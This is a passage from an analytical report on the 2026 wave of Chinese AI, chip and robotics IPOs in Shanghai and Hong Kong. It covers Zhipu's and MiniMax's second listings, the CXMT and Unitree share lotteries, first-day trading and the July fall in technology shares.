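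Unitree is the only one of the 15 with a confirmed listing by early December. Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot, DeepSeek and StepFun were still waiting, and Kunlunxin very likely was too. At least one other company had probably listed by then, because Enflame and CanSemi passed the exchange's review only two weeks after Unitree and, at Unitree's pace, would both have been trading by September.

Moonshot is the only company in the table whose date clearly slipped, partly because few of the others had given one. None of the companies is known to have switched exchanges after July, although Moonshot considered adding a Shanghai listing.

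### Zhipu's plan for Shanghai

Zhipu turned to Hong Kong in 2025 only after the CSRC gave it no feedback on its original plan to list in Shanghai, according to Caixin Global (2026). Its board approved a Shanghai listing on 1 June 2026, less than five months after its Hong Kong debut. By 17 June, tutoring had reached the acceptance stage, in which the CSRC's local office checks the securities firm's work.

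Zhipu plans to raise up to 15 billion yuan. 财经网's *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”，拟募资150亿元* (2026) reports that 12 billion would go to the company's general-purpose models, 2 billion to the platform through which customers use them and 1 billion to working capital. At Zhipu's rate of research spending in the first half of 2026, 12 billion yuan would last nearly three years.

In early July some Chinese media reported that Zhipu had withdrawn from tutoring for its A-share listing. The company replied on 7 July that this was seriously inconsistent with the facts (可杨, 2026, *智谱回应“A股上市辅导撤回”传闻*). Shareholders had approved the plan on 22 June, and Zhipu pointed out that the CSRC's website showed the tutoring as complete.

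Six days later, Zhipu raised far more in Hong Kong than it was seeking in Shanghai. It used a placing, in which a listed company sells new shares directly to a few chosen investors. 每日经济新闻's *智谱：完成配售新H股募资约314亿港元* (2026) reports that at least six investors bought 19.78 million shares at HK$1,588 each, for HK$31.4 billion (about 27 billion yuan). The new shares made up only 4.25% of Zhipu's Hong Kong shares after the sale. The money would cover nearly seven years of adjusted losses at the early 2026 rate, though Zhipu's spending is growing.

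With that much cash, Zhipu has little reason to rush its Shanghai listing, which may explain its pace. On 16 October, more than three months after Zhipu's tutoring ended, 东方财富网's *MiniMax更新IPO辅导备案进展* (2026) still listed completed tutoring as the company's latest step. If Zhipu had applied the next day and moved as fast as Moore Threads, its shares would have started trading there in about March 2027.

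The fall in Zhipu's share price also makes the Shanghai offering less attractive. The company planned to issue at most 38.8 million shares there, according to RTHK (2026). To raise 15 billion yuan, it would have to sell them for at least 387 yuan each, or about HK$450. Its Hong Kong shares closed at HK$1,660 on 17 June but traded at HK$524.50 on 16 October. If they fell another 14% or so, Zhipu could raise the full sum only by charging Shanghai investors more than the Hong Kong price.

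### MiniMax's plan for Shanghai

MiniMax is at an earlier stage and has committed to less. Two days after it signed its tutoring agreement with CITIC Securities in May, it told the Hong Kong exchange that the proposal was preliminary and might not go ahead, according to 雷达财经's *四年亏近27亿美元，2000亿AI巨头回A却被“泼冷水”？* (2026). A specific plan still needed approval from the board or shareholders and from regulators.

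MiniMax's shares fell 15.7% on the next trading day and 5.7% the day after. Investors may have disliked the prospect of more new shares from a company that had listed less than five months earlier. But MiniMax also released a new flagship model around that time, so the listing plan may not have been the only cause.

CITIC's second progress report covers the period from 10 July to 13 October. According to 东方财富网, MiniMax had set up its internal rules and governance but could still improve how it applied them. CITIC had also pressed the company to decide how it would spend the money from the listing. The next step was to prepare for the acceptance check that Zhipu reached in June, so MiniMax could not list by early December.

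According to the report, the company that would list is MiniMax Group Inc., the Cayman parent, so MiniMax appears to be seeking a listing as a red-chip company. Shanghai sets higher thresholds for red-chip companies, and MiniMax's falling market value makes them harder to meet. The company was worth about HK$209 billion in early June and HK$65 billion in mid-October. Issuing new shares equal to a tenth of the company would have raised about HK$21 billion at the June valuation but only HK$6.5 billion at the October one.

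### StepFun and GigaAI

Of the main AI labs, StepFun has the weakest public evidence of a planned listing, and it was still unwinding its offshore structure in November. 上海证券报's *科创板第五套标准扩围至大模型企业，智谱、MiniMax“回A”有望提速* named it in June among the labs that could benefit from Shanghai's new rules for AI developers. The article also named Baichuan, which makes medical models, and ModelBest, which makes models that run on phones and other devices. Neither of these two is in the table, because being eligible to list doesn't show that a company plans to.

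GigaAI, a Beijing startup, develops "world models", which predict how physical surroundings change and can help train robots and self-driving cars. Outlook Business, relaying Bloomberg's reporting, wrote in July that GigaAI was discussing a Hong Kong listing as early as 2026 and was close to a funding round that would value it at about $3 billion. The founder, Huang Guan, said on the record, "Globally, we'll be the first to IPO among world model startups." His statement is good evidence that GigaAI wants to list, but poor evidence of timing, because a founder looking for investors has a reason to sound confident.

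### Chip and robot makers

Baidu said in January that its AI chip unit, Kunlunxin, had filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing. Two unnamed sources later told The Information that Kunlunxin wanted a valuation of US$50 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Baidu’s AI chip unit Kunlunxin targets $64.6 billion Hong Kong IPO* (2026), whose headline gives the figure in Singapore dollars. Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

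The same sources said Kunlunxin had set an unusual condition, asking investors to buy chips worth three to seven times their planned investment in the IPO. If that applied to the whole $2 billion offering, investors would have to order $6 billion to $14 billion of chips.

Some of those investors may be cloud companies that need the chips anyway. But an investor who expects the shares to jump might buy chips it doesn't need to get an allocation, and those sales would end after the IPO. Kunlunxin's revenue would then overstate lasting demand for its chips. When its prospectus appears, one of the most useful figures will be the proportion of sales made to its own shareholders.

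YMTC (Yangtze Memory Technologies) makes flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. In May, it was preparing to list in Shanghai, according to Caixin Global's *Big Questions Loom as China’s Memory Chipmakers Prepare Blockbuster IPOs* (2026). Its revenue doubled to more than 20 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, and it had become profitable. Like CXMT, it is benefiting from an AI-driven memory shortage, so it has a reason to sell shares before memory prices fall.

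Smaller chip companies' listing plans are better documented than YMTC's. Global Times' *China's semiconductor companies speed up IPOs in 2026* (2026) describes four applications that advanced at the Shanghai exchange in the second half of June. Enflame designs AI processors, so it competes directly with Kunlunxin, Biren and Moore Threads. XPHOR planned to use part of its proceeds to make more of the light-based chips that connect machines in data centers.

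Unitree was much closer to listing than the other robot makers. The Shanghai exchange approved its application on 1 June, and sources told RTHK that it was aiming for a valuation of $7 billion. At the end of August, AGIBOT and Deep Robotics were only "looking to" list in Hong Kong or Shanghai, according to ABC News' *AI and robotics drive an IPO boom in China* (2026), an Associated Press story that gives no source for either plan.

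### How much money the exchanges raised

IPOs and secondary listings in Hong Kong and Shanghai raised more than $54 billion between January and late August 2026, according to figures from the data company LSEG reported by ABC News. They raised just over $46 billion in all of 2025. These figures cover companies in every industry, including clothes retailers such as Shein.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Baidu's chip unit Kunlunxin is targeting a $50 billion Hong Kong IPO* that share sales in Hong Kong alone raised nearly $44 billion in the first half of the year. That figure almost certainly includes placings by companies that had already listed. If it covered only new listings, adding the $8.6 billion that CXMT raised in July would leave less than $2 billion for every other Shanghai listing up to August and for Hong Kong's large listings that summer.

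The 15 companies in the table are a small part of the queue. Hong Kong alone had nearly 600 applications waiting at the end of October.

### Why so many companies hurried at once

High share prices are the best-documented reason. *Zhipu share sale* (Dina, 2026) described Zhipu's rise of about 2,000% by June as a rare chance to raise money. In its July placing, Zhipu raised HK$31.4 billion by issuing fewer than 20 million shares. At its January IPO price of HK$116.20, it would have had to issue 270 million, more than half as many as it already had. At the price on 16 October, it would have needed about 60 million.

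By then, investors who bought in the placing had lost two-thirds of their money on paper. The existing shareholders gained from the timing because they gave up a much smaller part of the company than they would have at the later price. Any founder or finance chief who followed Zhipu's share price that year would have learned to sell shares while prices were high.

Policy gave companies a second reason to move together. Regulators had held back loss-making applicants for two years before reopening the route, and nobody could be sure how long it would stay open. Zhipu's first Shanghai plan had already stalled. The new rules for AI developers came out on 17 June, the same day Zhipu reached the acceptance stage. 上海证券报 wrote that the rules gave Zhipu and MiniMax more certainty.

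Zhipu's revenue already met the fourth standard, so the rules probably helped it only as a sign that officials would welcome its application. Investment bankers told 上海证券报 that a mainland listing would also give labs access to China's social security fund and state-backed industrial funds. Their firms earn fees from such listings, but the point is reasonable.

Redemption rights can give a private company a deadline to list. For example, a fund might invest 1 billion yuan with the right to demand its money back, plus 8% simple interest a year, if the company hasn't listed within five years. If the fund used that right at the deadline, the company would owe it 1.4 billion yuan, and may already have spent the cash on computing. An IPO normally ends the right, so the founder has a strong reason to list before then.

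These rights may help explain why Zhipu and MiniMax listed in January, since investors in both had been able to make the company buy back their shares under some conditions. They can't explain the second listings in Shanghai. They could matter at StepFun, GigaAI or Moonshot, but those companies' agreements with investors are private, so there is no direct evidence that any of them is acting because of a deadline.

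Some rivals appear to be competing to list. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong a day apart and made their Shanghai announcements a day apart. China Daily called the pursuit of dual listings a race. The first company of its kind to list can benefit from its rarity, because investors who want that kind of business have no other listed company to buy. That is presumably why Huang wants GigaAI to be first. The advantage fades as others list, and 东方财富网 gives the loss of this rarity value as one reason for MiniMax's fall.

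A rival's listing also puts pressure on companies that had meant to stay private. In his letter of December 2025, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, argued that private markets were still the more efficient way for an AI startup to raise money. Zhipu's placing then raised about $4 billion in one sale. Yang was partly right, since Moonshot went on to raise billions privately at rising valuations, but a listed rival can raise a sum like Zhipu's whenever its share price is high.

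Smaller companies had one more reason to list early because they feared that the largest offerings would draw money away from them. In May, Caixin Global reported concern that CXMT and YMTC would do this to other technology shares. Analysts at private funds estimated that CXMT's offering and the rise in its market value afterward could reduce the money available to those shares by 5% to 10%. They assumed an offering of 29.5 billion yuan ($4.3 billion), but CXMT raised about twice that, and the offerings of YMTC, Kunlunxin, Moonshot and DeepSeek were still to come.

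### The risk of a crowded queue

Each company has reason to list before investor demand runs short, but if they all hurry, they can cause that shortage and all end up worse off. If ten companies list within a few months, investors have to choose among them, and the later ones may have to accept lower prices.

Borrowing adds to the danger because investors who bought shares on credit may have to sell when prices fall. By the end of May, investors had bought a net 91.8 billion yuan of chip shares on credit, according to Caixin Global. Technology companies had also driven almost the whole market rally, so there was little money in other sectors that could move into technology shares if buyers ran short. A company that listed while prices were falling would face fewer buyers, and its rivals' shares would be cheaper.

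The record sums raised by August show that investors could absorb many new shares, though the later companies may still have sold theirs at poor prices. Jacob Cooke, chief executive of the consultancy WPIC, told the Associated Press that AI was taking up much of the appetite for risk that would otherwise have gone to a company like Shein. Shein did list at a fraction of its peak valuation, but changes to American and European import rules had also hurt its business, so its low valuation is only weak evidence that AI drew investors away.

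Companies that list later get some help from those that went first. Before January, there was no listed Chinese AI lab to compare them with. Moonshot's bankers can now point to Zhipu's and MiniMax's revenue, margins and share prices, and investors know better what to look for in the accounts. The comparison helped sellers in June, when Zhipu was worth more than HK$1.3 trillion. By mid-October it was worth HK$256 billion, and bankers would have found it much harder to justify a high price for a new lab.

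The risk of waiting also depends on how much cash a company has. Since July, Zhipu, like DeepSeek, has probably had enough to wait out a bad market. StepFun and GigaAI, which have not announced sums close to theirs, have more to lose if investors tire of new AI shares before they list.

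## Subscription records: how many small investors applied

Small investors' demand for new shares showed no sign of weakening in July and August 2026. About 9.43 million accounts applied for CXMT's shares, a record for the STAR Market, and 9.78 million applied for Unitree's a few weeks later. News reports gave more attention to the oversubscription ratio, which is the number of shares applied for divided by the number on offer. Unitree's ratio was 34 times CXMT's, although only 4% more accounts applied.

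### How to apply in Shanghai

Unitree's offering announcement, printed in the China Securities Journal (2026), contains the full rules for retail investors.

1. **Open a STAR Market account.** When the board opened in 2019, an individual needed at least 500,000 yuan in cash and securities and two years of trading experience.
2. **Own other Shanghai shares.** The investor's holdings must average at least 10,000 yuan over the 20 trading days that end two days before the application.
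3. **Enter units.** Every 5,000 yuan of holdings allows the investor to enter one unit of 500 shares. No investor may apply for more than a thousandth of the shares first set aside for retail investors. At Unitree, that meant 6,000 shares, or 12 units.
4. **Wait for the lottery.** The exchange gives every unit a number, and each winning number buys 500 shares.
5. **Pay after winning.** Winners have until two trading days after the application to put the money in their accounts.

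Applying costs nothing, and a winner can back out by not paying. Only an investor who does this three times within 12 months faces a penalty, a six-month ban from applying.

Before the lottery, the company may have to move shares from institutions to retail investors. CXMT's offering announcement, also in the China Securities Journal (2026), sets the transfer at 5% of the public offering if retail investors apply for more than 50 times the shares available to them, and at 10% if they apply for more than 100 times. The public offering excludes shares for strategic investors, who buy at the IPO price and agree not to sell for a set period.

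CXMT took applications on 16 July, held the lottery the next day and collected payment on 20 July. Trading began a week after that.

### One unit in the CXMT lottery

CXMT reported 7,702,207 winning lots in its lottery notice. Retail investors had applied for 243.93 times the shares available to them. After the 10% shift of shares from institutions to retail investors, that fell to about 212 times, so 0.47% of the lots applied for won.

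A lot of 500 shares at 8.66 yuan cost 4,330 yuan. CXMT closed its first day up 466%, so a winner who sold at that price made about 20,200 yuan. Multiplying that profit by the winning rate gives an expected gain of about 95 yuan for each unit entered.

Applicants could make a fair guess at the closing price in advance. Liu mentioned brokers' scenarios that implied a gain of about 36 yuan a share. At the final winning rate, a unit would then have been worth about 85 yuan on average.

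The 95 yuan is 1.9% of the 5,000 yuan of shares an investor needed for each unit. Investors who already owned those shares and meant to keep them gained this amount on average at no extra cost, but a 2% fall in the shares would have erased the gain for anyone who bought them only to qualify. The STAR 50, an index of leading companies on the board, had fallen nearly 20% from its 1 July peak by the time of the lottery, according to DealStreetAsia.

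Investors applied for about 1.63 billion units through 9.43 million accounts, an average of 173 per account. Applying for that many required owning at least 870,000 yuan (about $127,000) of Shanghai shares. A minority of rich applicants probably raise that average, and companies can also apply in the retail portion, but many of these "small investors" were still fairly wealthy.

Luo Yi, a 60-year-old investor from Sichuan in Liu's article, applied for 86,000 shares (172 units), almost exactly the average. Luo had roughly a 70% chance of winning at least one lot. An applicant with the minimum holdings of 10,000 yuan could enter two units and had a less than 1% chance.

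An applicant with 250 units was certain to win. The exchange numbers each application's units consecutively, and the winning numbers included every one ending in 188, 438, 688 or 938. Those endings are 250 apart, so any 250 consecutive numbers included a winning number. To enter that many units, an applicant had to hold 1.25 million yuan of shares.

Most people who apply for a Shanghai IPO win nothing, but CXMT had 82 winning lots for every 100 accounts. Its listing notice shows that retail winners received 3.85 billion of the 4.50 billion shares that could trade on the first day. Institutions had to keep 70% of theirs for six months. Nearly all the potential sellers that morning were therefore lottery winners. CXMT also warned investors in the notice not to follow the crowd blindly into newly listed shares.

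### Why Unitree's multiple was so much higher

Unitree's lottery took place on 11 August. The account numbers below come from 可杨, and the averages and expected gains are calculated from the published figures.

| | CXMT | Unitree |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that applied | 9.43 million | 9.78 million |
| Average units per account | 173 | 11 |
| Oversubscription before the shift | 243.93 times | 8,288.82 times |
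| Lot-winning rate | 0.471% | 0.0181% |
| Winning lots | 7,702,207 | 19,414 |
| Cost of a lot | 4,330 yuan | 75,400 yuan |
| First-day gain on a lot | 20,200 yuan | 474,600 yuan |
| Expected gain per unit | 95 yuan | 86 yuan |
| Expected gain per average account | 16,500 yuan | 940 yuan |

The Unitree gain is based on the 629.4% first-day rise given in DealStreetAsia's *When will the music stop for China's AI listing boom?* (2026). A unit in either lottery was worth about the same, but the average CXMT applicant could enter many more units. Unitree's lottery was therefore much less valuable to enter, despite its far higher multiple.

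The cap on applications explains most of this. Suppose a company offers 1 million shares to retail investors, which limits each account to applying for 1,000. If 5 million accounts apply for the maximum, the applications total 5 billion shares, or 5,000 times the number on offer. If the company offers 2 million shares instead, the cap doubles and the multiple is still 5,000. When every account applies for the maximum, the multiple is the number of accounts divided by 1,000.

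Unitree came close to this. Its cap of 6,000 shares was slightly less than a thousandth of the initial retail portion, so its 9.78 million accounts could have produced a subscription multiple of at most about 9,070. The average applicant applied for 11 of the 12 units allowed, so investors would mostly have submitted the same application however enthusiastic they were about robots.

The older listing of the chip designer 燦瑞科技 also fits this pattern. It drew only 3.02 million accounts, according to 格隆匯's *燦瑞科技(688061.SH):回撥後網上發行中籤率為0.04980103%*, but its multiple was 2,713. That is 11 times CXMT's multiple, with less than a third as many accounts.

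Most CXMT applicants would have held far too little in Shanghai shares to apply for the maximum. If the company used the same one-thousandth rule, the cap was more than 660,000 shares, and an investor needed about 6.7 million yuan of Shanghai shares to apply for that many. CXMT also enlarged the retail portion several times over after setting its initial size, which lowered the multiple further.

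The winning rate is also easy to misread, because it applies to units rather than accounts. The average account in Unitree's offering had 11 units, so about 20 accounts in every 10,000 won. Gasgoo's *Making 200,000 Yuan on a Single Winning Lot?* (2026) took the rate to mean that fewer than two accounts in 10,000 would win.

### What applicants were showing

High subscription multiples show that people expected the shares to rise on the first day, but they are weak evidence of whether those people believed in the company. An investor who thought CXMT was worth only 12 yuan a share had a good reason to apply at 8.66. Someone who thought it was worth less than 8.66 might also have applied, expecting other buyers to pay more on the first morning.

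The sums implied by the applications are also misleading. CXMT's retail investors applied for about 7.1 trillion yuan of shares, but they never needed to have that much money. The winners owed 33.4 billion yuan in total, less than half a percent of the amount applied for. That was still a substantial amount to collect in one day, and Caixin's *ChangXin IPO Tests China's Market Liquidity After Drawing Heavy Retail Demand* (2026) described the pressure such a large offering can put on the rest of the market.

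The number of accounts is a better measure of interest, because an investor may use only one account in each offering. The number rose by about 360,000 between CXMT and Unitree, a small increase given that CXMT's winners had just made several times their money. Perhaps most eligible investors who follow IPOs were already applying in July.

The share of winners who failed to pay is only a limited check on their confidence. Paying is the first step that puts an applicant's money at risk, and an investor who expected a loss could refuse. But with a likely gain of 20,000 yuan on a lot costing 4,330, even a nervous winner had good reason to pay.

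### "Frenzy" or caution?

The South China Morning Post described the applications as a "frenzy". A day later, Reuters saw caution in the same applications, in a story that DealStreetAsia carried. Reuters' main evidence was the lot-winning rate, which was the highest in the STAR Market's history. The previous record was roughly 0.3%, at the display maker Everdisplay Optronics.

One possible explanation is that CXMT was selling far more shares. It raised 57.9 billion yuan before any extra shares. Unitree expected to raise about 6.10 billion, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). A larger offering doesn't necessarily have a higher winning rate, because it may attract more applications and has a higher cap. The allotment figures make it possible to check whether size was enough in this case.

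CXMT's retail portion grew in three steps:

| Source of shares | Billion shares |
|---|---|
| Initial retail portion | 0.67 |
| Shares set aside for strategic investors but not allotted to them | 1.68 |
| Extra shares sold through the over-allotment option | 1.00 |
| Shares moved from institutions because of high retail demand | 0.50 |
| Final retail portion | 3.85 |

Without the 1.68 billion shares from the strategic portion, the same applications would have given a winning rate of about 0.25%, below Everdisplay's record. Measured against the initial retail portion alone, CXMT's subscription multiple would have been about 1,220 instead of 243.93.

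Those shares probably became available because of the price, not because strategic investors lost interest. They had committed sums in yuan, and their final allotments came to 14.4 billion yuan, almost half of the 29.5 billion that CXMT originally needed for its projects. But the IPO price made the whole offering worth nearly twice that 29.5 billion, so the same money bought only about a quarter of the shares instead of half.

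CXMT's offering set records for both the number of applicants and their chances of winning shares, and the extra supply of shares explains how both could happen. Some investors may have applied because the offering was so large. Luo's account manager had said that a sale of that size could give better odds than most mainland IPOs.

Reuters had better evidence of caution in the falling share prices. Falling prices also reduce the value of people's holdings, and so the number of units they may enter, even if they are just as keen to apply. Investors may well have been somewhat cautious in July, but the record winning rate is poor evidence of how cautious they were.

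"Frenzy" is a reasonable word if it means that a huge number of people applied. It is less convincing as a description of their state of mind, since applying was free and offered a good chance of making money. The word fits much better for people who bought CXMT on the exchange at more than five times the IPO price, because they had to risk their own money.

### Paying up front in Hong Kong

Hong Kong IPOs divide their shares between institutions and retail investors. Retail applicants normally have to put up the money for all the shares they request, and are refunded for any they don't receive. They don't need to own other Hong Kong shares, so their cash and credit limit how many they can request.

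The retail portion often starts small and grows if demand is high, up to a limit. For specialist technology companies listing under Chapter 18C, it has typically started at 5% of the offering and could rise to 20%. A company can also favor small applications when it allots shares, so someone who applies for ten times as many shares may receive much less than ten times the allotment.

Cha and Li (2026), in *AI chip designer Biren’s shares surge 76% on debut in Hong Kong*, reported that Biren raised $717 million in January. If the retail portion started at 5%, it was worth about $36 million, and applications for more than 2,300 times that amount totaled more than $80 billion.

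Borrowing can produce totals like that. An investor with HK$10,000 who borrows another HK$90,000 from a broker can apply for HK$100,000 of shares, which adds ten times as much to the subscription multiple as applying without the loan. If every applicant for Biren's shares had borrowed on those terms, the multiple of 2,300 would have been only 230 counting just the investors' own money.

The loan makes applying more expensive than in Shanghai. At 5% interest, borrowing HK$90,000 for a week costs about HK$86, whether or not the investor receives any shares. A Hong Kong applicant who borrows therefore has to be fairly confident of a first-day gain. But one applicant with a large loan can raise the multiple as much as ten applicants without loans, so the multiple still doesn't show how many people applied.

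Biren's 2,300 times, CXMT's 244 and Unitree's 8,289 can't be meaningfully ranked, because Biren's Hong Kong figure depends on credit, while the Shanghai figures for CXMT and Unitree depend on share ownership and the cap.

### Purchases linked to DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng had links to both Shanghai offerings, mainly through High-Flyer. Liu reported that more than 150 High-Flyer fund products made valid institutional bids for CXMT before it set its price. They bid 8.78 yuan a share, slightly above the final price.

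High-Flyer's funds had worse odds than retail investors in CXMT's offering. Private funds were in a class of institutions that received only 0.12% of the shares they requested, about a quarter of the retail rate. Large requests were also normal among institutions, which sought 2,760.67 times the shares initially available to them in Unitree's offering, according to another notice in the China Securities Journal (2026).

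In August, Liang's investment firms received the largest allotment of Unitree shares among private fund managers, 可杨 reported. High-Flyer entered 155 products in the offering, but another firm, Yanfu, entered 271. The ten private fund managers with the most products were all leading quantitative firms like High-Flyer, and together they entered 1,473 products. With so many similar funds applying, High-Flyer's purchases look like a routine attempt to profit from IPOs and are weak evidence that Liang had a particular view of memory chips or robots.

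DeepSeek's own purchase is stronger evidence. The AI lab bought 933,399 Unitree shares for 140.8 million yuan as a strategic investor and accepted a 36-month lock-up, compared with 12 months for the investment arms of China National Petroleum and China Southern Power Grid. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said his company and DeepSeek had agreed to work together on general AI research, robots and large models.

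At the end of Unitree's first day, DeepSeek had a paper gain of about 890 million yuan, more than its reported loss for the first seven months of the year. Unlike the winners of the retail lottery, it can't sell its shares until August 2029.

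## Trading data: first-day gains and the July fall in technology shares

According to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's newsletter for July 2026, CXMT closed its first day of trading up 465.82%, even though the STAR 50 index fell 25.90% over the month.

CXMT's first-day gain is measured from the IPO price of 8.66 yuan, which only investors with an allotment could pay, while the index's July fall is measured from market prices on 30 June and so shows how people who already owned technology shares fared.

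### CXMT's first day

TrendForce's *CXMT Lists on the STAR Market* (2026) gives the opening, highest and closing prices on 27 July. The midday price comes from Xinhua's *China's memory chipmaker CXMT surges 531 pct in record-breaking debut* (2026).

| Time | Price | Gain on the IPO price | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 49.50 yuan | 472% | 3.31 trillion yuan |
| End of the morning | 54.65 yuan | 531% | 3.66 trillion yuan |
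| Day's high | 55.03 yuan | 535% | 3.68 trillion yuan |
| Close | 49.00 yuan | 466% | 3.28 trillion yuan |

News reports often mixed up the different measures of the first-day gain. The next morning, CNA's *What is CXMT* (2026) reported a gain of "more than 500 per cent", although the shares had closed well below that. *CXMT’s blockbuster IPO will test whether China’s memory makers are ready* (Ang, 2026) also put the debut gain at over 500%. Caixin's figure of "more than 470%" is closest to the gain at the opening price.

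Almost all of CXMT's first-day gain came before trading opened at 49.50 yuan, so investors who bought on the exchange missed most of it. Anyone who bought at the opening price was down 1% by the close, and anyone who bought at the day's high was down 11%. About 122 billion of the day's 141 billion yuan in trades took place in the morning, so most of the day's buyers probably ended the day with a paper loss.

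CXMT was the first A-share to trade more than 100 billion yuan in a day, according to Global Times' *Chinese chipmaker CXMT shares surge on Shanghai debut* (2026). TrendForce reports that the rush disrupted some brokers' systems.

CXMT's free float was only 4.50 billion shares, or 6.73% of the total, according to its listing notice. Mainland investors can't resell A-shares until the day after they buy them, so nearly every share sold on 27 July came from someone with an IPO allotment. Turnover was 141 billion yuan, which even at the day's highest price means that at least 2.57 billion shares were sold, or 57% of the free float. Institutions could sell only 0.65 billion shares, so retail investors with allotments must have sold at least about half of their shares on the first day.

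### Who held the gains

The paper gains below are based on the closing price of 49 yuan. Caixin estimated the first two, and the others are calculated from the allotments in the listing notice.

| Holder | Paper gain | When they can sell |
|---|---|---|
| Hefei city government and affiliates | 1.16 trillion yuan | Mostly from July 2029 |
| Alibaba | More than 156 billion yuan | July 2027 or later |
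| Retail lottery winners | 155 billion yuan | Immediately |
| Institutions in the IPO | 88 billion yuan | 30% immediately, the rest after six months |
| Strategic investors in the IPO | 67 billion yuan | After 12 to 36 months |

Alibaba gained about as much as all the lottery winners combined. The newly listed company had about 3.46 million shareholders after its IPO, nearly all of them retail investors who had won shares in the lottery, so the average winning account gained about 45,000 yuan.

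Winners of about 13,000 lots did not pay for their shares. They gave up a paper gain of 266 million yuan, which went to the underwriters, the securities firms that had agreed to buy any unpaid shares.

### Why the price could move so far in a day

A STAR Market share can normally rise or fall by at most 20% a day. The limit doesn't apply during a new share's first five trading days, which for CXMT were 27 to 31 July. Under the limit, CXMT would have needed at least ten trading days to rise from 8.66 to 49 yuan. Investors can also borrow to buy a new STAR share from its first trading day, and CXMT warned in its notice that this could make the price less stable.

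The lack of a price limit explains how fast the price moved, but the IPO price does more to explain the size of the gain. At 8.66 yuan a share, CXMT was valued at 309 times its 2025 profit, but memory prices had soared since then, and the company expected a profit of 50 to 57 billion yuan for the first half of 2026. China Daily's *Chinese chipmaker sets Shanghai IPO price* (2026) put its market value at the IPO price at about 579 billion yuan. That was only five or six times annual profit at the expected first-half rate, compared with about 30 times at the first day's close.

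Later figures support the profit forecast. According to Yicai's *China's Listed Memory Chipmakers Swing to Over CNY100 Billion Profit* (2026), the 12 memory chipmakers listed on the mainland together earned 117.2 billion yuan in the first half, and CXMT contributed most of it. The group had lost 502 million yuan a year earlier.

Those profits may not last. Between 2015 and 2025, the price of DRAM ranged from $1.78 to $7.89 per gigabyte, and CXMT lost 16.3 billion yuan in 2023, when DRAM prices were low. The company warned that its growth in early 2026 might be unsustainable. A share price of 30 times profit is therefore much riskier for CXMT than for a company with steady earnings.

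### How much CXMT raised

Reports of CXMT's proceeds range from 29.5 billion to more than 66 billion yuan. The lowest figure, in Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026), was the company's original target. At 8.66 yuan a share, the basic offering raised 57.9 billion yuan, or 57.6 billion after costs.

An over-allotment option accounts for the higher figure. It allowed the underwriters to sell 15% more shares than the basic offering, and worked as follows:

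1. The underwriters sold 1.003 billion extra shares to retail investors at 8.66 yuan. To have shares to deliver, they arranged for strategic investors to receive some of theirs later.
2. If the market price fell to 8.66 yuan or below within 30 days, the investment bank CICC could use the money from the extra shares to buy CXMT shares on the exchange, which would support the price.
3. If CICC bought fewer than 1.003 billion shares, it could have CXMT issue the rest at 8.66 yuan. The strategic investors would then get their delayed shares.

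The total is 66.6 billion yuan if the option is fully used. CXMT almost certainly received the full amount, because CICC could have bought shares on the exchange only if the price had fallen 82% from its first-day close within a month.

The exchange's monthly total also supports the figure of 66.6 billion yuan for CXMT. Two companies listed on the STAR Market in July and raised 67.61 billion yuan between them. If CXMT raised 66.6 billion, the other company, the drug developer Trinomab, raised about 1 billion. The lower figure of 57.9 billion for CXMT would mean that Trinomab raised 9.7 billion, which is implausible because its whole market value was 11.5 billion at the end of July, after its shares had more than tripled on their first day.

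A smaller discrepancy in the dollar figures comes from the exchange rate. China Daily converted 57.9 billion yuan to $8.1 billion, while Chan (2026), in *A Chinese chip maker's shares surged 466% in their first day*, gave at least $8.6 billion.

### Did the IPO drain money from other shares?

Retail investors who won allotments in CXMT's IPO and institutional investors had to pay for their shares on Monday, 20 July. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 21)* (2026) reported that the IPO was "taking the blame" for a severe fall in technology shares. The retail investors paid 33.3 billion yuan that day, while technology hardware shares had net outflows of more than 23 billion yuan.

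One explanation for the July fall is that investors who won allotments of new shares sold other shares to pay for them, which pushed prices down. Some must have done so, but outflow figures can't show how many. Every share sold also has a buyer, so these figures usually measure whether buyers or sellers were more eager to trade, and sellers can be eager for many reasons.

Comparing the payments with ordinary trading gives a sense of scale.

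| Sum | Amount | Share of Shanghai's average daily turnover in July | Share of the STAR Market's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail payments, 20 July | 33.3 billion yuan | 2.6% | 7.3% |
| Retail and institutional payments, 20 July | 52.1 billion yuan | 4.1% | 11.4% |
| First-day trading in CXMT, 27 July | 141.2 billion yuan | 11.2% | 30.8% |

The retail payments were small next to the market's daily trading, but this comparison probably understates their effect because turnover counts the same money each time it changes hands. If most investors are trading back and forth, an extra 33 billion yuan of selling can move prices noticeably, especially if the selling is concentrated in a few technology shares.

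A stronger objection is that the STAR 50 had already lost nearly 20% before the lottery, when no retail investor yet owed money for the shares. Investors might have sold early to raise cash, but that would have reduced the number of units they could enter in the lottery. The payments may have deepened the fall on and after 20 July, but they can't explain most of the overall decline.

The debut itself may have done more damage. Caixin reported that it "siphoned liquidity from the broader market" and set off a sell-off in chip shares. The money spent on CXMT went to the sellers, who could use it to buy other shares. But chip shares could fall even if no money left the exchange, because buyers might sell other chipmakers to pay for CXMT, while lottery winners who sold CXMT might buy bank shares or keep the cash.

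### High valuations and the global sell-off

Technology shares were very expensive before July. The STAR 50 rose about 64% in the first half of the year, so it was still up nearly 22% for 2026 after July's fall. The newsletter gives each index's price-earnings ratio at the end of July, based on the previous year's profits and excluding loss-making companies.

| Index | Price-earnings ratio | Change in July |
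|---|---|---|
| STAR 50 | 102 | −25.9% |
| CSI 500 | 29 | −17.0% |
| SSE Composite | 17 | −6.4% |
| CSI 300 | 15 | −7.9% |
| SSE 50 | 12 | −2.2% |

The more expensive indexes generally fell further. At its end-of-June level, the STAR 50 would have had a valuation ratio of about 138. Prices that high can keep rising only on very good news, and investors who have just made 64% have a reason to sell and secure their profits. Forced sales by people who had bought chip shares on credit may have added to the fall.

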